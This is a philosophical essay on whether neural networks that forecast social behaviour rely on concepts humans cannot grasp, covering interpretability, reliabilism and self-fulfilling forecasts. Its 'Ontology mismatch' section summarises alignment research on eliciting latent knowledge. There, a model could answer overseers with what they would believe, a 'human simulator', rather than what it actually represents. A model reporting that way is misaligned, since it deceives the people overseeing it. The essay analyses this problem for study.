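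Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that McGinn conflates two kinds of failure. People are *representationally* closed to a property if they can never produce a true theory of it, and *psychologically* closed to a theory if they can never grasp it intuitively, even once they have it. Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn needs to show representational closure, but that his evidence, such as bafflement and a sense of mystery, supports only psychological closure.

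Their distinction fits trained networks well. An engineer who has the weights already has an exact account of how the network sorts its inputs, unlike the monkey, which has no theory of electrons to look at. But people can have a copy of the network's account of society, however accurate it is, and apply it without any idea why it works. To rule out alien concepts, someone would have to show that people who have such an account can also come to understand it.

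### Deutsch and the Principle of Explanatory Optimism

McGinn's argument moves from rats and monkeys to people, as if their powers of understanding differed only in degree. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch gave a reason to doubt this, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss as explanatory universality. They model it on computing. A basic pocket calculator can't play chess however long it runs, but a general-purpose computer can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A better processor makes the computer faster but doesn't let it compute anything new. If understanding has a similar threshold, monkeys could be below it and people above it, and we could infer nothing about human limits from the monkey's ignorance of electrons.

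Spelled out for networks, the argument would need these premises:

1. Some minds are universal explainers, meaning that each can understand whatever any other mind in the same class understands.
2. Human beings are universal explainers.
3. Networks that contain explanatory knowledge belong to the same class or a lower one.

It would follow that people could understand everything such a network knows. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state this conclusion as the Strong Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which says that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence that holds explanatory knowledge, "within some explanatory complexity class". Their Weak Principle replaces "everything important" with "most important behaviour".

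They call both principles conjectures and say they offer no arguments for them. They also leave open what an explanatory complexity class is. This is a serious gap because the analogy with computing depends on exact definitions, and no one has supplied equivalent ones for understanding. If the class were defined as exactly those intelligences that humans can understand, the Strong Principle would be true by definition and therefore useless.

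Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue instead that the principles are important. If most of a model's concepts were incomprehensible to the people studying it, there would be no obvious way to do mechanistic interpretability, and they say that a convincing case against even the Weak Principle should make researchers reconsider what they work on. This is a good reason to investigate the principles, but the field's dependence on them doesn't make them more likely to be true.

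Neither principle covers every predictor of social behaviour. Both concern intelligences with explanatory knowledge, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that a network may have memorised some answers or rely on a collection of faulty heuristics. A network that forecasts reposts from ten thousand unrelated correlations might contain no explanation to extract. The Weak Principle would also still be true if people could understand 95 per cent of what drives a network's behaviour, and the patterns behind the network's advantage over human forecasters could all be in the other 5 per cent.

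### Whether running a computation amounts to understanding it

People can already carry out any network's computation by hand, which is one part of what universality implies. At one multiplication a second, a person would need about 32 years to compute a single forecast from a network that uses each of its billion weights once, though every step would be easy.

A person can carry out all of a network's computation without understanding it, even when the concept involved is ordinary. Take the rule about 20 accounts, on which a post trends if an odd number of them share it. A small network can compute this rule. Someone could work through the network's arithmetic for a thousand posts, get every answer right, and never notice that the answers depend on whether the number is odd, despite having known the difference between odd and even since childhood.

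Fazi (2021) writes in *Beyond Human* that merely reproducing AlphaGo's calculation would hardly count as meaningful understanding. That seems right, and it rules out the easiest argument for optimism, that people could understand a network's concept by working through its calculation. But it gives little support to the view that some concepts lie beyond all human understanding, because the person with the thousand posts has failed to understand something that isn't alien.

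A defender of Deutsch can reply that universal explainers do more than follow steps. They also guess what the steps achieve and test the guess, and somebody who thought to count the sharers would soon find the rule. But the dispute is about whether there is always a guess that a person could make and understand. The mathematics of universal computers guarantees that one machine can imitate another, but not that there is a shorter or clearer account of what the other machine is doing.

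### "In principle"

Strong Explanatory Optimism allows people time, memory devices, cognitive tools and "good, concise explanations". Allowing the last of these assumes away most of the difficulty, because a sceptic doubts that there will always be a concise explanation that a person can follow.

Real readers don't have unlimited time either. Someone who read for eight hours every day for fifty years, at 250 words a minute, would get through about 2.2 billion words. Nobody could therefore finish an explanation of three billion words, although it might be comprehensible in principle. A team could divide it up, but then perhaps nobody would understand the whole. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention a similar worry about modern science, which the philosopher Edmund Husserl thought had become too specialised for anyone to have a unified view of it.

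Defenders of closure also talk about what is possible in principle. Vlerick and Boudry point out that a truth doesn't count as closed to people merely because they lack the time, interest or resources to find it. Both sides can therefore agree that a pattern is out of reach for everyone now alive and still disagree about whether it is alien. Their disagreement doesn't matter to an analyst who wants to know by next month why a forecast went wrong.

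Aids also make it unclear who is doing the understanding. Nagel's "us" excludes anyone whose faculties have improved dramatically. A person with a notebook is surely still one of us, but someone whose "cognitive tool" is a second network that interprets the first and outputs the answer may understand no more than before. So Nagel could be right about unaided minds while Ayonrinde and Jaburi are right about aided ones, depending on how much of the reasoning the aids do.

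### Fazi on incommensurable abstractions

Nagel and McGinn write about minds in general, whereas Fazi, a philosopher of media and technology, writes about deep learning. She starts with AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo. It learned Go by playing against itself, beginning with random moves and using no records of human games. She takes the programme's success as a sign that machines can form abstractions independently of human ones.

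Her other example is a network that learns to recognise handwritten zeros. A person might notice that a zero looks like an upright oval. The network detects complicated patterns of darker and lighter pixels, stored as grids of numbers, and Fazi claims that people could not have abstracted these patterns themselves. More generally, she argues that two parties can share an abstraction only if they have some experience in common. In her view, people and computing machines have none, so their abstractions are *incommensurable*, meaning that there is no common standard for comparing them. Researchers who try to translate a network's reasoning into human terms may therefore find nothing to translate.

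The example of the zeros doesn't fit this well. People label the training images and judge the network by whether its answers match theirs, so they share a standard with it, at least for the results. Hinton's family-tree network had no experience of having relatives or growing up, yet one of its units came to represent generation. Shared experience may help with communication, but these cases suggest that shared subject matter can be enough for some concepts. A network trained on records of what people do shares much more subject matter with us than AlphaGo Zero did.

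Fazi takes the word "incommensurable" from Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, who used it in the 1960s to describe successive scientific theories. Davidson thought their position undermined itself, remarking that Kuhn brilliantly described science before a revolution in the language that came after it. A similar objection could be made to Fazi's clear English account of how the network finds a zero. She could reply that an outline of a method isn't the method itself, and that she never says comparison is impossible. She wants a more radical version of incommensurability than Kuhn's, designed for machines.

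But Kuhn's version of incommensurability, which Fazi reports with approval, doesn't imply that any concept is beyond human understanding. Kuhn distinguished translating a term from interpreting it. People can learn to understand a term that has no equivalent in another theory's language, much as a student learns a new science without translating each term into an old one. By that standard, a network's abstraction could be incommensurable with every human concept and still be teachable. Fazi also writes that these abstractions are inexpressible "at present", which is a much safer claim than that people could never have formed them.

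### What each side would accept as evidence

Davidson left almost no room for evidence of a completely alien system of concepts. He was tempted by the view that any evidence that people couldn't interpret an activity would also be evidence that the activity wasn't speech, though he thought this view needed an argument. For a local gap, he would want a large body of successful translation around it. A network that people could read almost entirely, except for one important direction, would therefore be better evidence of a concept beyond human understanding than a network nobody could read at all.

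McGinn's standard would be harder to meet. Since a record of failure isn't conclusive, he looks for a reason why the failure had to happen, as there is for the Humean mind's inability to conceive of atoms. Meeting this standard for a machine's concept would require a tested theory of how people form concepts, and a demonstration that, according to the theory, people could not form this one. McGinn's argument from rats and monkeys does not include such a theory.

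Ayonrinde and Jaburi want theorists to define the two principles exactly and then prove or refute them. Without a proof, progress on particular networks would still support optimism, if it met their strict standard of *explanatory faithfulness*, which requires an explanation to match the network's activations at each layer as well as its final answers. If an analyst could state a rule, use it to predict those intermediate activations for new posts, and say in advance where the network would go wrong, it would be hard to maintain that humans could not represent the network's abstraction. Fazi might still say that the analyst had built a human substitute that the machine does not need, but if the substitute matched at every layer, her claim would have no consequence that an observer could check.

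Evidence for an alien concept would have to be of several kinds. Suppose that deleting a certain direction in a network reliably ruined its forecasts, that a long search for a shorter description had failed, and that hundreds of people trained on examples for a year had all stopped improving at the same low level. Suppose also that a theory of human learning had predicted that level beforehand. McGinn could reasonably count this as a case of closure. A follower of Deutsch could reply that the trainees had lacked the right explanation, and no trial, however long, would prove that none existed.

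## What it would mean to predict something that cannot be told

Suppose a network forecasts well, deleting one of its directions ruins the forecasts, and nobody ever learns what that direction picks out. People might still know exactly what the network was forecasting, such as "This post will pass a million views," which anyone can check against the view counter. They can then state the outcome, meaning the event or state that the network predicts, but not the basis, meaning the pattern that the prediction rests on.

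It would be stranger if people could not state the outcome either. A network might forecast that thousands of users will soon form a new kind of grouping that people have no word for, unlike a party, a fan club or a trade. It is less clear that this is a prediction, because nobody can say what is being predicted. People easily confuse this case with one where they can state the outcome but not the pattern behind it, and then they take a network's skill at forecasting view counts as evidence that machines can foresee things beyond description.

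### Scoring without an explanation

You can score a forecast without an explanation, using only the probability it gave and the result. One common method gives the forecaster a penalty of −log₂(p) bits, where p is the probability they gave to what happened. The penalty is 1 bit if that probability was 50 per cent, about 3.32 bits if it was 10 per cent, and zero if it was 100 per cent. Forecasters can expect the smallest penalty if they give the probabilities they believe.

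If 100 of 1,000 posts spread widely, a forecaster who knows only this rate gives every post a 10 per cent chance. The forecaster's log loss is 3.32 bits for each post that spreads and about 0.152 bits for each of the other 900, which comes to 469 bits in all, or 0.469 per post. A second forecaster gives 200 of the posts a 50 per cent chance each and the remaining 800 no chance. If the 200 include all 100 posts that spread, the log loss is 1 bit for each of the 200 and zero for the rest. That comes to 200 bits, or 0.2 per post, a gain of about 0.27 bits per post over the first forecaster.

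Someone who picked 200 posts at random would have less than one chance in 10^80 of including all 100, so the score is strong evidence that the rival had information about which posts would spread. But it doesn't show whether anyone could put that information into words, because a network with unreadable internals could get the same score as a person who had noticed that only videos ever spread.

Some philosophers want more from a prediction than accuracy. Lohse (2024), in *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, discusses a model by the economist Thomas Schelling in which two types of household live on a grid. Households object only when too many of their neighbours, say more than 70 per cent, are of the other type, yet they end up in separate neighbourhoods. The only way to find the final pattern is to run the model step by step. The philosopher Mark Bedau suggested that some people would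 therefore deny that the result is a prediction. Lohse replies that this would disqualify much of what scientists call prediction. A computer that finishes the run before the real neighbourhood changes has still forecast the change.

Lohse seems right, but he also relies on our understanding how a forecast is produced, which we lack with trained networks. Everyone understands the rules that households follow in Schelling's model, so we can see why the forecast works, even though nobody can shorten it. A trained network multiplies its inputs by numbers that nobody chose. Its forecasts still arrive ahead of time, which is Lohse's main reason for counting something as a prediction, but they don't bring the same understanding.

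### Popper, MacIntyre and the wheel

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the future course of history. He was attacking historicism, his name for theories, such as Marxism, that claim to work out the next stages of history from scientific laws. *HISTORICAL LAWS*, a review of the book, gives his main argument in roughly these steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
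2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

Popper supported the second premise by saying that people cannot anticipate today what they will know only tomorrow. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* uses the internet as an example. If somebody in 1957 had clearly understood what the internet would be and how it would work, that idea would have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

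Alasdair MacIntyre developed the argument in chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981), using an example of Popper's. Someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and a companion asks what a wheel is. Once the first person has explained rims and spokes, the prediction is pointless, because that person has just invented the idea of the wheel. MacIntyre concluded that predicting a radically new concept is incoherent, since whoever states the prediction has to supply the concept. His other examples include Greek tragedy, quantum mechanics and Martin Luther's doctrine of justification by faith alone. A social grouping built around an idea nobody has had yet would be another example.

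MacIntyre's claim covers only radically new concepts. Jules Verne could write about flying machines before anyone built an aeroplane because his readers already knew about birds and machines, and only had to combine the two. MacIntyre also accepted that people can often explain an innovation afterwards, even if no one could have predicted it.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper derives his second premise from a definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but don't know now, then nobody can have it now. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because it is impossible to know the answers you don't know. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. This seems a fair criticism of Popper's claim to have a strictly logical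 refutation. It is weaker against the wheel example, and the article agrees that unforeseen discoveries will probably continue to influence history.

MacIntyre added an argument from mathematics that is weaker than the one about the wheel. He imagined a program that picks out formulas mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. He argued that such a program would have to tell provable formulas from unprovable ones, which Alonzo Church had shown no program can do. But Church ruled out only a program that gets every formula right. If a program gives each of a hundred conjectures a 70 per cent chance of being proved within ten years, and mathematicians then prove about seventy of them, it has forecast well without contradicting Church's result.

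### Whether silence helps

In the Stone Age story, the trouble starts when the speaker explains the wheel to someone else. Suppose instead that a traveller arrives from a valley where carts are common. She watches a tribe drag logs, notices that they have started putting round branches underneath, and privately bets that they will have wheels within ten years. She may well be right, and her prediction is coherent because the wheel only has to be new to the tribe, not to her.

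Popper and MacIntyre give a reason to think that no predictor can foresee a concept that is radically new to it. A network could still forecast a social grouping that no person has thought of, without putting the prediction into words, but only if it already draws the distinction on which that grouping will depend.

That is hard to arrange, because the traveller learned about wheels at home, while a network learns from records of what people have done so far. If a future grouping depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, those records may contain hardly any trace of it. Training also fixes what a network can distinguish. X's ranking model, for example, has no output for a new kind of action that X might introduce next year. An embedding may place a new crowd of users in a region that used to be empty, but that region belongs to a space the network already had, rather like Verne's flying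 machine. If users come to differ in a way that the embedding doesn't record at all, the network is in no better position than the tribe.

Popper thought his argument extended to machines. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his claim that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods. As worded, this applies to a machine that forecasts its own results, but it leaves room for one that forecasts what other people will do, at least if its forecasts don't affect them, since people can change what they do when they hear a forecast. Popper also allowed for ordinary social prediction, such as an economist's forecast of what will happen under certain conditions, as long as new knowledge doesn't affect the result.

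People may also be able to predict an event under one description but not under another. MacIntyre imagined a chess player whose identical twin always makes the same moves as he does in the endgame. When the player hears that his brother faced the same position yesterday, he can predict that he will make his brother's move, but unless he knows what that move was, he can't predict that he will move the knight. An analyst could be in a similar position if she had good reason to think that "the grouping the network has marked" will appear by June. Like "whatever raises unit 3,041", that phrase only identifies something, so she couldn't use it to work out what the grouping will be like.

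### How people could check such a prediction

Engineers could test a forecast that they cannot put into words by deriving consequences that they can describe. For example, the network's output might imply that the 5,000 marked accounts will reply to one another three times as often by June. If they do, the forecast has passed a test, but only of the reply rate, and a more ordinary cause, such as a football tournament, might have had the same effect. If several unrelated consequences all came true, they would be harder to attribute to other causes.

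A measuring instrument would get closer to the grouping itself. People used thermometers for well over a century before physicists could explain what temperature was, and they had reason to trust the readings when thermometers of different designs agreed. Here, the instrument would be a program that goes through June's records and lists the members of the grouping. It would have to be separate from the network that made the forecast, because if a network used the same internal state for both tasks, its measurements might match its forecasts whatever the users did.

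Suppose the network marks 50 of 1,000 accounts in January, and in June a separately trained program finds a cluster of 50. Two random lists would share two or three accounts on average. If these lists share 30, the network has probably predicted something, though nobody can say what. The engineers should first check that the 30 weren't already a cluster in January, because if they were, a forecast of no change would have been just as good.

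An intervention can show whether what the network has found affects the outcome. Suppose the network forecasts a grouping of this kind in each of forty communities and marks ten links between users in each as crucial. The platform could hide the marked links in twenty communities, chosen at random, and hide ten other links in each of the other twenty. If groupings mostly failed to form where the marked links were hidden but formed elsewhere, those links probably helped groupings form. This test also requires an instrument or a visible consequence that shows whether a grouping has formed.

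All this assumes that the network's internal state is about the future. Every unit has some value at every moment, but most of those values don't predict anything. A state predicts something only if a later record could show it to be wrong. Suppose a unit is on for half of the 1,000 posts. If a tenth of the posts spread whether the unit is on or off, knowing its value doesn't improve the best forecast, which still leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty per post. If 20 per cent spread when it is on and none when it is off, the best forecast leaves about 0.361 bits, so the unit carries about 0.108 bits of information per post about whether it will spread.

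The engineers need to choose the unit and the outcome before they see the results, because out of 1,000 useless units, about 50 will pass a test that a useless unit passes 5 per cent of the time. Even a unit that passes fairly may predict the outcome without representing it. A barometer helps people forecast tomorrow's rain, but it measures today's air pressure. Anyone who claims that a network represents a future grouping that nobody can describe must rule out that it is only tracking a present condition, which might be easy to describe.

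### Relying on what nobody can explain

People often have to act on a forecast before they can check it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare predictions without explanations to an oracle's prophecies. They argue that the content of such a prediction gives you no reason to believe it, so you need an outside reason, such as a record of past success or some knowledge of how engineers trained the model.

Philosophers had already encountered this problem in computer simulation. In 2009 Paul Humphreys called a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes knowing them all impossible. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) treat the relevant elements as the steps of a justification and ask whether the person can access and check every step.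 A program that prints "hello world" isn't opaque to someone who understands the computer's circuits. Most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to people, because human lifespans and memory are too limited for anyone to survey all the steps.

Being essentially opaque is a much weaker condition for a forecaster to meet than using an alien concept. A network could be too big for anyone to survey even if each of its features stood for something as ordinary as "nurse", so showing that a forecaster is opaque does little to support the inexpressibility premise.

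If people must survey the steps before they are justified in believing a result, opacity means they aren't justified in believing most simulations. Julian Newman, whom Durán and Formanek discuss, blames opacity on bad practice and argues that well-designed software has modules people can inspect and correct. Durán and Formanek answer that good software engineering also creates opacity, since programmers deliberately hide low-level details from one another. Newman's remedy would help even less with a trained network, since no programmer divided its internal workings into modules.

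Durán and Formanek propose *computational reliabilism* instead. It adapts Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. On this view, people can rely on a simulation without knowing how it works, much as they rely on their eyes. Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable: verification and validation (roughly, checks that the program calculates correctly and that its results fit the real system), tests of whether results survive changes in the assumptions, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

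Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends this to machine learning and stresses that reliability is more than a track record. His example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort ID photos into "criminal" and "non-criminal". They used over 1,850 photos, including about 1,120 of people without convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Durán treats this as being right about 95 per cent of the time, but the score is actually the chance that the network ranks a random photo from one group above a random photo from the other. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which they took as evidence that the original result wasn't overfitting.

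Durán argues that Wu and Zhang still had no justification for believing that anyone is a criminal because of their face. He says inspecting the network wouldn't provide one, because it would justify the output with the same functions that produced it. He seems right that the score isn't enough. The labels show whom the police wanted or the courts had convicted, not who committed crimes, and a network that can sort one collection of photos may not be able to judge strangers. But he underrates inspection. If it had shown that the network relied on shirt collars, that would have been an excellent reason to distrust the network, even if no such finding could prove it right.

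Inspection helps most when people already have words for what they find. Durán also describes BenevolentAI, a system that researchers used to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Its knowledge graph shows that baricitinib inhibits a protein called AAK1, and that inhibiting AAK1 may make it harder for the virus to enter cells. A pharmacologist can assess that explanation, but would have learned very little if the graph had linked baricitinib to unit 3,041 and unit 77. So if the inexpressibility premise is true of some forecaster, people who rely on that forecaster need outside evidence of the sort Durán recommends.

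They would also have less of that evidence. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) reports that Durán and his co-authors sort the signs of reliability into technical performance, the use of accepted theories and principles, and fit with the goals of the communities that have to accept the results. Nobody can compare a pattern with accepted theory without knowing what the pattern is. When the basis of a forecast can't be put into words, the evidence consists mostly of tests and past results, and Durán's example shows how far these can mislead.

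*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) draws a more modest conclusion, that a reliable process gives people "defeasible reasons" (reasons that later information can defeat) to use its outputs in their actions and further thinking. The paper also treats complementarity, roughly the ability of a person and a machine to do better together than either does alone, as one sign of reliability. This could help with unexplained forecasts, because if an analyst and a network together regularly forecast better than the network alone, the analyst probably has some idea of when to overrule it, even if she can't explain how it works.

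### When conditions change

A track record is least reliable when conditions change. Suppose the forecaster who gave 200 of the 1,000 posts a 50 per cent chance now gives the other 800 a 1 per cent chance instead of none. In a normal month, the average penalty is only about 0.21 bits per post. Then conditions change, and in the next thousand posts only 50 of the 200 rated at 50 per cent spread, along with 50 of the 800 rated at 1 per cent. Each of those 50 unexpected successes adds a penalty of 6.64 bits. The average rises to about 0.54 bits per post, which is worse than the 0.469 of someone who gave every post a 10 per cent chance.

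Anyone who scores the forecasts will notice this, but only after a thousand bad ones. If people had known that the favourites were all videos, and that the platform was about to stop promoting videos, they could have expected the forecasts to get worse. An explanation is useful even when it doesn't make forecasts more accurate, because it can help people see where a track record no longer applies.

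The network's flags can become less reliable even if the pattern stays the same. In Wu and Zhang's collection, about two photos in five came from the wanted or convicted group. If the face network really does sort 95 per cent of each group correctly, and it is used on 10,000 people of whom 1 per cent belong to that group, it will correctly flag 95 people and wrongly flag 495 others. Only about 16 per cent of the people it flags will belong to the group.

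Durán would reply that reliability is a tendency to give true results over an appropriate range of cases, and that a past record is only a sign of it. This definition is better, but somebody still has to decide which range is appropriate. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* makes a related point about disagreements between doctors and diagnostic systems. Reliabilism suggests following whichever is more reliable, but which one is more reliable can depend on the level at which you compare them.

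The same thing can happen with posts. Imagine that a network and an analyst both forecast the outcomes of 900 ordinary posts and 100 about breaking news. The network gets 855 of the ordinary posts and 50 of the breaking news posts right, while the analyst gets 810 and 70. The network is better overall, with 905 correct against 880, but an editor with a post about an earthquake should probably use the analyst's forecast. The editor knows this only because people already recognize breaking news as a category. If the network does badly on a type of post that nobody can describe, the editor can't tell when to ignore its forecast.

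An organisation's past behaviour may be a particularly poor guide to its future behaviour. Lohse discusses the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who thought that an organisation can respond differently to the same event at different times because its response depends on how its history has changed it. If so, a network trained on old events and responses would be learning from an organisation that has since changed. Lohse doesn't accept that this makes social systems unpredictable in principle. A network could also be given more of the organisation's history, but there is still good reason to expect prediction to be difficult in practice.

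The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes an experiment in which Keyon Vafa and his colleagues simulated tens of millions of planetary orbits using Newton's laws and trained a transformer on them. The transformer predicted the planets' later positions very accurately. But when the researchers trained it further to give the forces acting on the planets, its answers made no sense, and they implied different laws of gravity for different parts of the data. The article concludes that the transformer had learned a collection of rules of thumb that worked for the solar systems in its training set.

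Accurate forecasts don't prove that a model has found a deep hidden pattern. The researchers used a simple law to make the data, and the network predicted well without finding it. Society may have no such law, in which case a patchwork could be the best any forecaster can do.

### Ontology mismatch

Sometimes people can describe an outcome but can't observe it. A platform's managers might want to know whether a fast-growing community consists of real people or of accounts run by a fraudster. A network trained to predict likes and replies may well represent the difference, because fake accounts behave differently later on, but it outputs only predicted likes and replies.

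Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu examined this kind of problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center. In their main example, a network predicts what a camera in a vault will show, and the vault's owner wants to know whether a diamond is still inside. A thief could take the diamond and put something in front of the camera so that everything looks normal. The network may represent the theft while correctly predicting a normal picture. They looked for a way to train a *reporter*, an added component that answers the owner's questions using what the network represents.

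If the reporter is trained on cases where people know the answer, two very different reporters would do equally well. A *direct translator* converts the network's internal state into an answer about the diamond. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the screen would believe and outputs that. The two differ only where the person would be wrong. Suppose moderators on the social platform have correctly labelled 10,000 accounts as real or fake. Both kinds of reporter can match all 10,000 labels, so training on them does not favour the translator. But for a fake account that would fool the moderators, the translator would output "fake" and the simulator would output "real".

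A direct translator may also be much harder to build because of ontology mismatch. An ontology here is the set of things and properties that a person or model uses to represent the world. The owner thinks about diamonds and thieves, but the network might represent the vault in some other way, with no part that corresponds to "diamond". *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* compares this to putting a person in a room with a computer that simulates the scene molecule by molecule. Even if the person understands that you want to know what is really going on, they still have to work it out from the molecules.

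The same post argues that human concepts are themselves hard to specify. People have some way of deciding whether a thing is a tree, but a good enough fake can fool them. A network that has to predict what people do will benefit much more from modelling this fallible method than from modelling what is "actually" a tree. You could define an actual tree as whatever people would call one after studying biology for as long as they liked, but the post points out that they might never settle on an answer, or might settle on a wrong one. Social concepts seem even harder to specify, because it isn't clear that there is a fact about whether a quarrel was "actually" harassment apart from what thoughtful people would eventually conclude.

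The post's author expects the mismatch to grow as models become more capable, but hopes that some abstractions are useful to any good predictor, which would make translation easier. Hinton's family-tree network, with its familiar properties, is weak evidence for that hope. The author describes the post as quickly written and perhaps confused, and it includes no experiment. One commenter suggested that models trained on human feedback will have to learn how human words match up with real things. The author replied that the person giving the feedback can still be fooled, for instance by a papier-mâché tree.

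Ontology mismatch can occur without any alien concepts, since the translation from molecules to diamonds may just be long. Even a working reporter would not make it possible to put the basis of the network's judgment into words. It could correctly answer whether the accounts were fake and still leave the platform's managers with no idea how the network distinguished fake accounts from real ones. The managers could test the reporter by creating fake accounts good enough to fool their own moderators and checking whether it identified them as fake. But this would only cover the kinds of fake accounts the managers knew how to make.

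## Forecasts that come true or fail because they are told

Announcing a forecast can change the outcome, even when the forecast is easy to put into words. If depositors believe a forecast that their bank will run out of cash by Friday, they withdraw their money, and a bank that was sound on Monday may be empty by Friday. The sociologist Robert Merton described such a case in a 1948 essay and called it a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a false belief leads people to act in ways that make it true. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts, as when a navigation app forecasts a jam on a bridge, drivers choose another route, and the bridge stays clear.

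A prediction is reflexive if announcing it changes the chance that it comes true. Unlike a forecast about a grouping with no name, which people have no words to announce, a reflexive prediction can be stated plainly, so it does not support the inexpressibility premise. It matters more for the capture premise, because a network whose forecasts affect people may seem to have captured a regularity that those forecasts helped create.

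### When a published forecast can still be true

Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the worry about published forecasts back to him. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, answered him by proving that a published forecast can be true even though people react to it. Herbert Simon published a similar proof about election polls the same year.

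Suppose some voters like to back a winner, so when a newspaper publishes a forecast that a candidate will get a share p of the vote, the candidate actually gets f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. If the newspaper forecasts 60 per cent, the candidate gets 50 per cent, and the forecast is false. If it forecasts 40 per cent, the candidate gets 40 per cent, so the forecast is true even though it changes how people vote.

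Let f(p) be the vote share that results when a forecast of p is published. If f has no jumps, at least one forecast will come true when published. A vote share lies between 0 and 1, so f(0) is at least 0 and f(1) is at most 1. As p rises from 0 to 1, the difference f(p) − p therefore starts at zero or above and ends at zero or below. Since the difference has no jumps either, it must equal zero somewhere, and the forecast at that point is true. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which gives the same result for several quantities at once.

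Publishing a forecast can make it false if people's response changes abruptly at some value. Suppose a navigation app publishes the share of drivers who will take a bridge. If the forecast is below 50%, drivers expect a clear road and 70% of them take the bridge. Otherwise only 30% do. No published forecast can come true, because the share is always 70% or 30%, and publishing either figure produces the other. Someone who knows how drivers react could still see the app publish 40%, privately predict 70%, and be right.

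Real crowds always respond to forecasts in jumps, since 1,000 voters can change a vote share only in steps of a tenth of a percentage point. If no step is bigger than that, at least one possible forecast will still be right to within a tenth of a point after it is published. But if many people switch at the same published number, every possible forecast may miss by more than that.

The newspaper can know that a true forecast exists without knowing what it is. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster has to know the whole response to the forecast, including how far people believe it. Suppose half the voters ignore newspapers and split evenly between the candidate and everyone else. The candidate's overall share becomes 0.35 + 0.25p, so a forecast of 40 per cent now produces a result of 45 per cent, and the true forecast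 is about 47 per cent.

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in social forecasting is getting the private forecast right, meaning the one that is not announced. Palacio-Vera finds that whether this holds depends on how people respond to one another. His model contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as drivers avoiding a jam might. It also contains "trackers", who do the same as others, as depositors do in a bank run. If there are enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, a public forecast can be correct even when no private one could be, because the announcement determines what people do.

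The 1954 result also has limits in more complicated economies. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied markets under uncertainty and found that, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

Perdomo gets round jumps in how people respond by randomising the forecast. Each day, the navigation app could toss a coin and publish either 0.49 or 0.51. Drivers respond to 0.49 with 0.7 and to 0.51 with 0.3, so the average forecast and the average outcome are both 0.5. Perdomo proves that an efficient algorithm can find such a randomised forecaster however people respond, and can make its errors average out across many groups of cases as well as overall. But this is a weak kind of accuracy, because anyone who looked separately at the days with each forecast would find the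 app wrong by 0.21 every time.

Perdomo also shows that such forecasts can be useless. In his example, an event's chance is 0.01 above the published forecast if that forecast is 0.5 or less, and 0.01 below it otherwise. A forecaster who switches between 0.5 and a number just above it passes every test that treats nearly equal forecasts nearly alike, yet explains none of the variation in what happens. A forecaster who always publishes 0 has an average squared error of 0.01 instead of about 0.25, because the event then happens only 1 per cent of the time. This second forecaster understands people no better than the first, and is more accurate only because the forecast made them more predictable.

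### Retraining on the results of a model's own forecasts

Even an unannounced forecast can change an outcome if someone acts on it. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction *performative* when it influences the outcome it aims to predict. In their example, a bank expects a loan applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) includes an example of the opposite effect, in which a school gives extra help to students who a model predicts will not graduate. If the help works, the model's forecasts look wrong.

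Engineers usually respond to changing data by retraining. When the model causes the change, each retrained model changes the data again. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if it has the lowest expected error on the data that its own use produces. Retraining a stable model on that data gives the same model back.

In the election example, suppose the newspaper publishes each result as its next forecast. Starting from 0.6, it publishes 0.5, then 0.45, then 0.425, and the distance from 0.4 halves each time. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles down like this if ε < γ/β, where:

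- ε limits how far the data shift when the model's parameters change by one unit;
- γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards as the parameters move away from their best values;
- β limits how fast the slope of the error changes as the parameters or the data change.

For a single number scored by squared error, γ and β are equal, so ε must be below 1. It is 0.5 in the election example. If the response were f(p) = 1 − p instead, ε would be 1. A forecast of 0.5 would come true, but a newspaper that started at 0.8 would alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 forever. In the bridge example, where no stable forecast exists, retraining alternates between 0.7 and 0.3.

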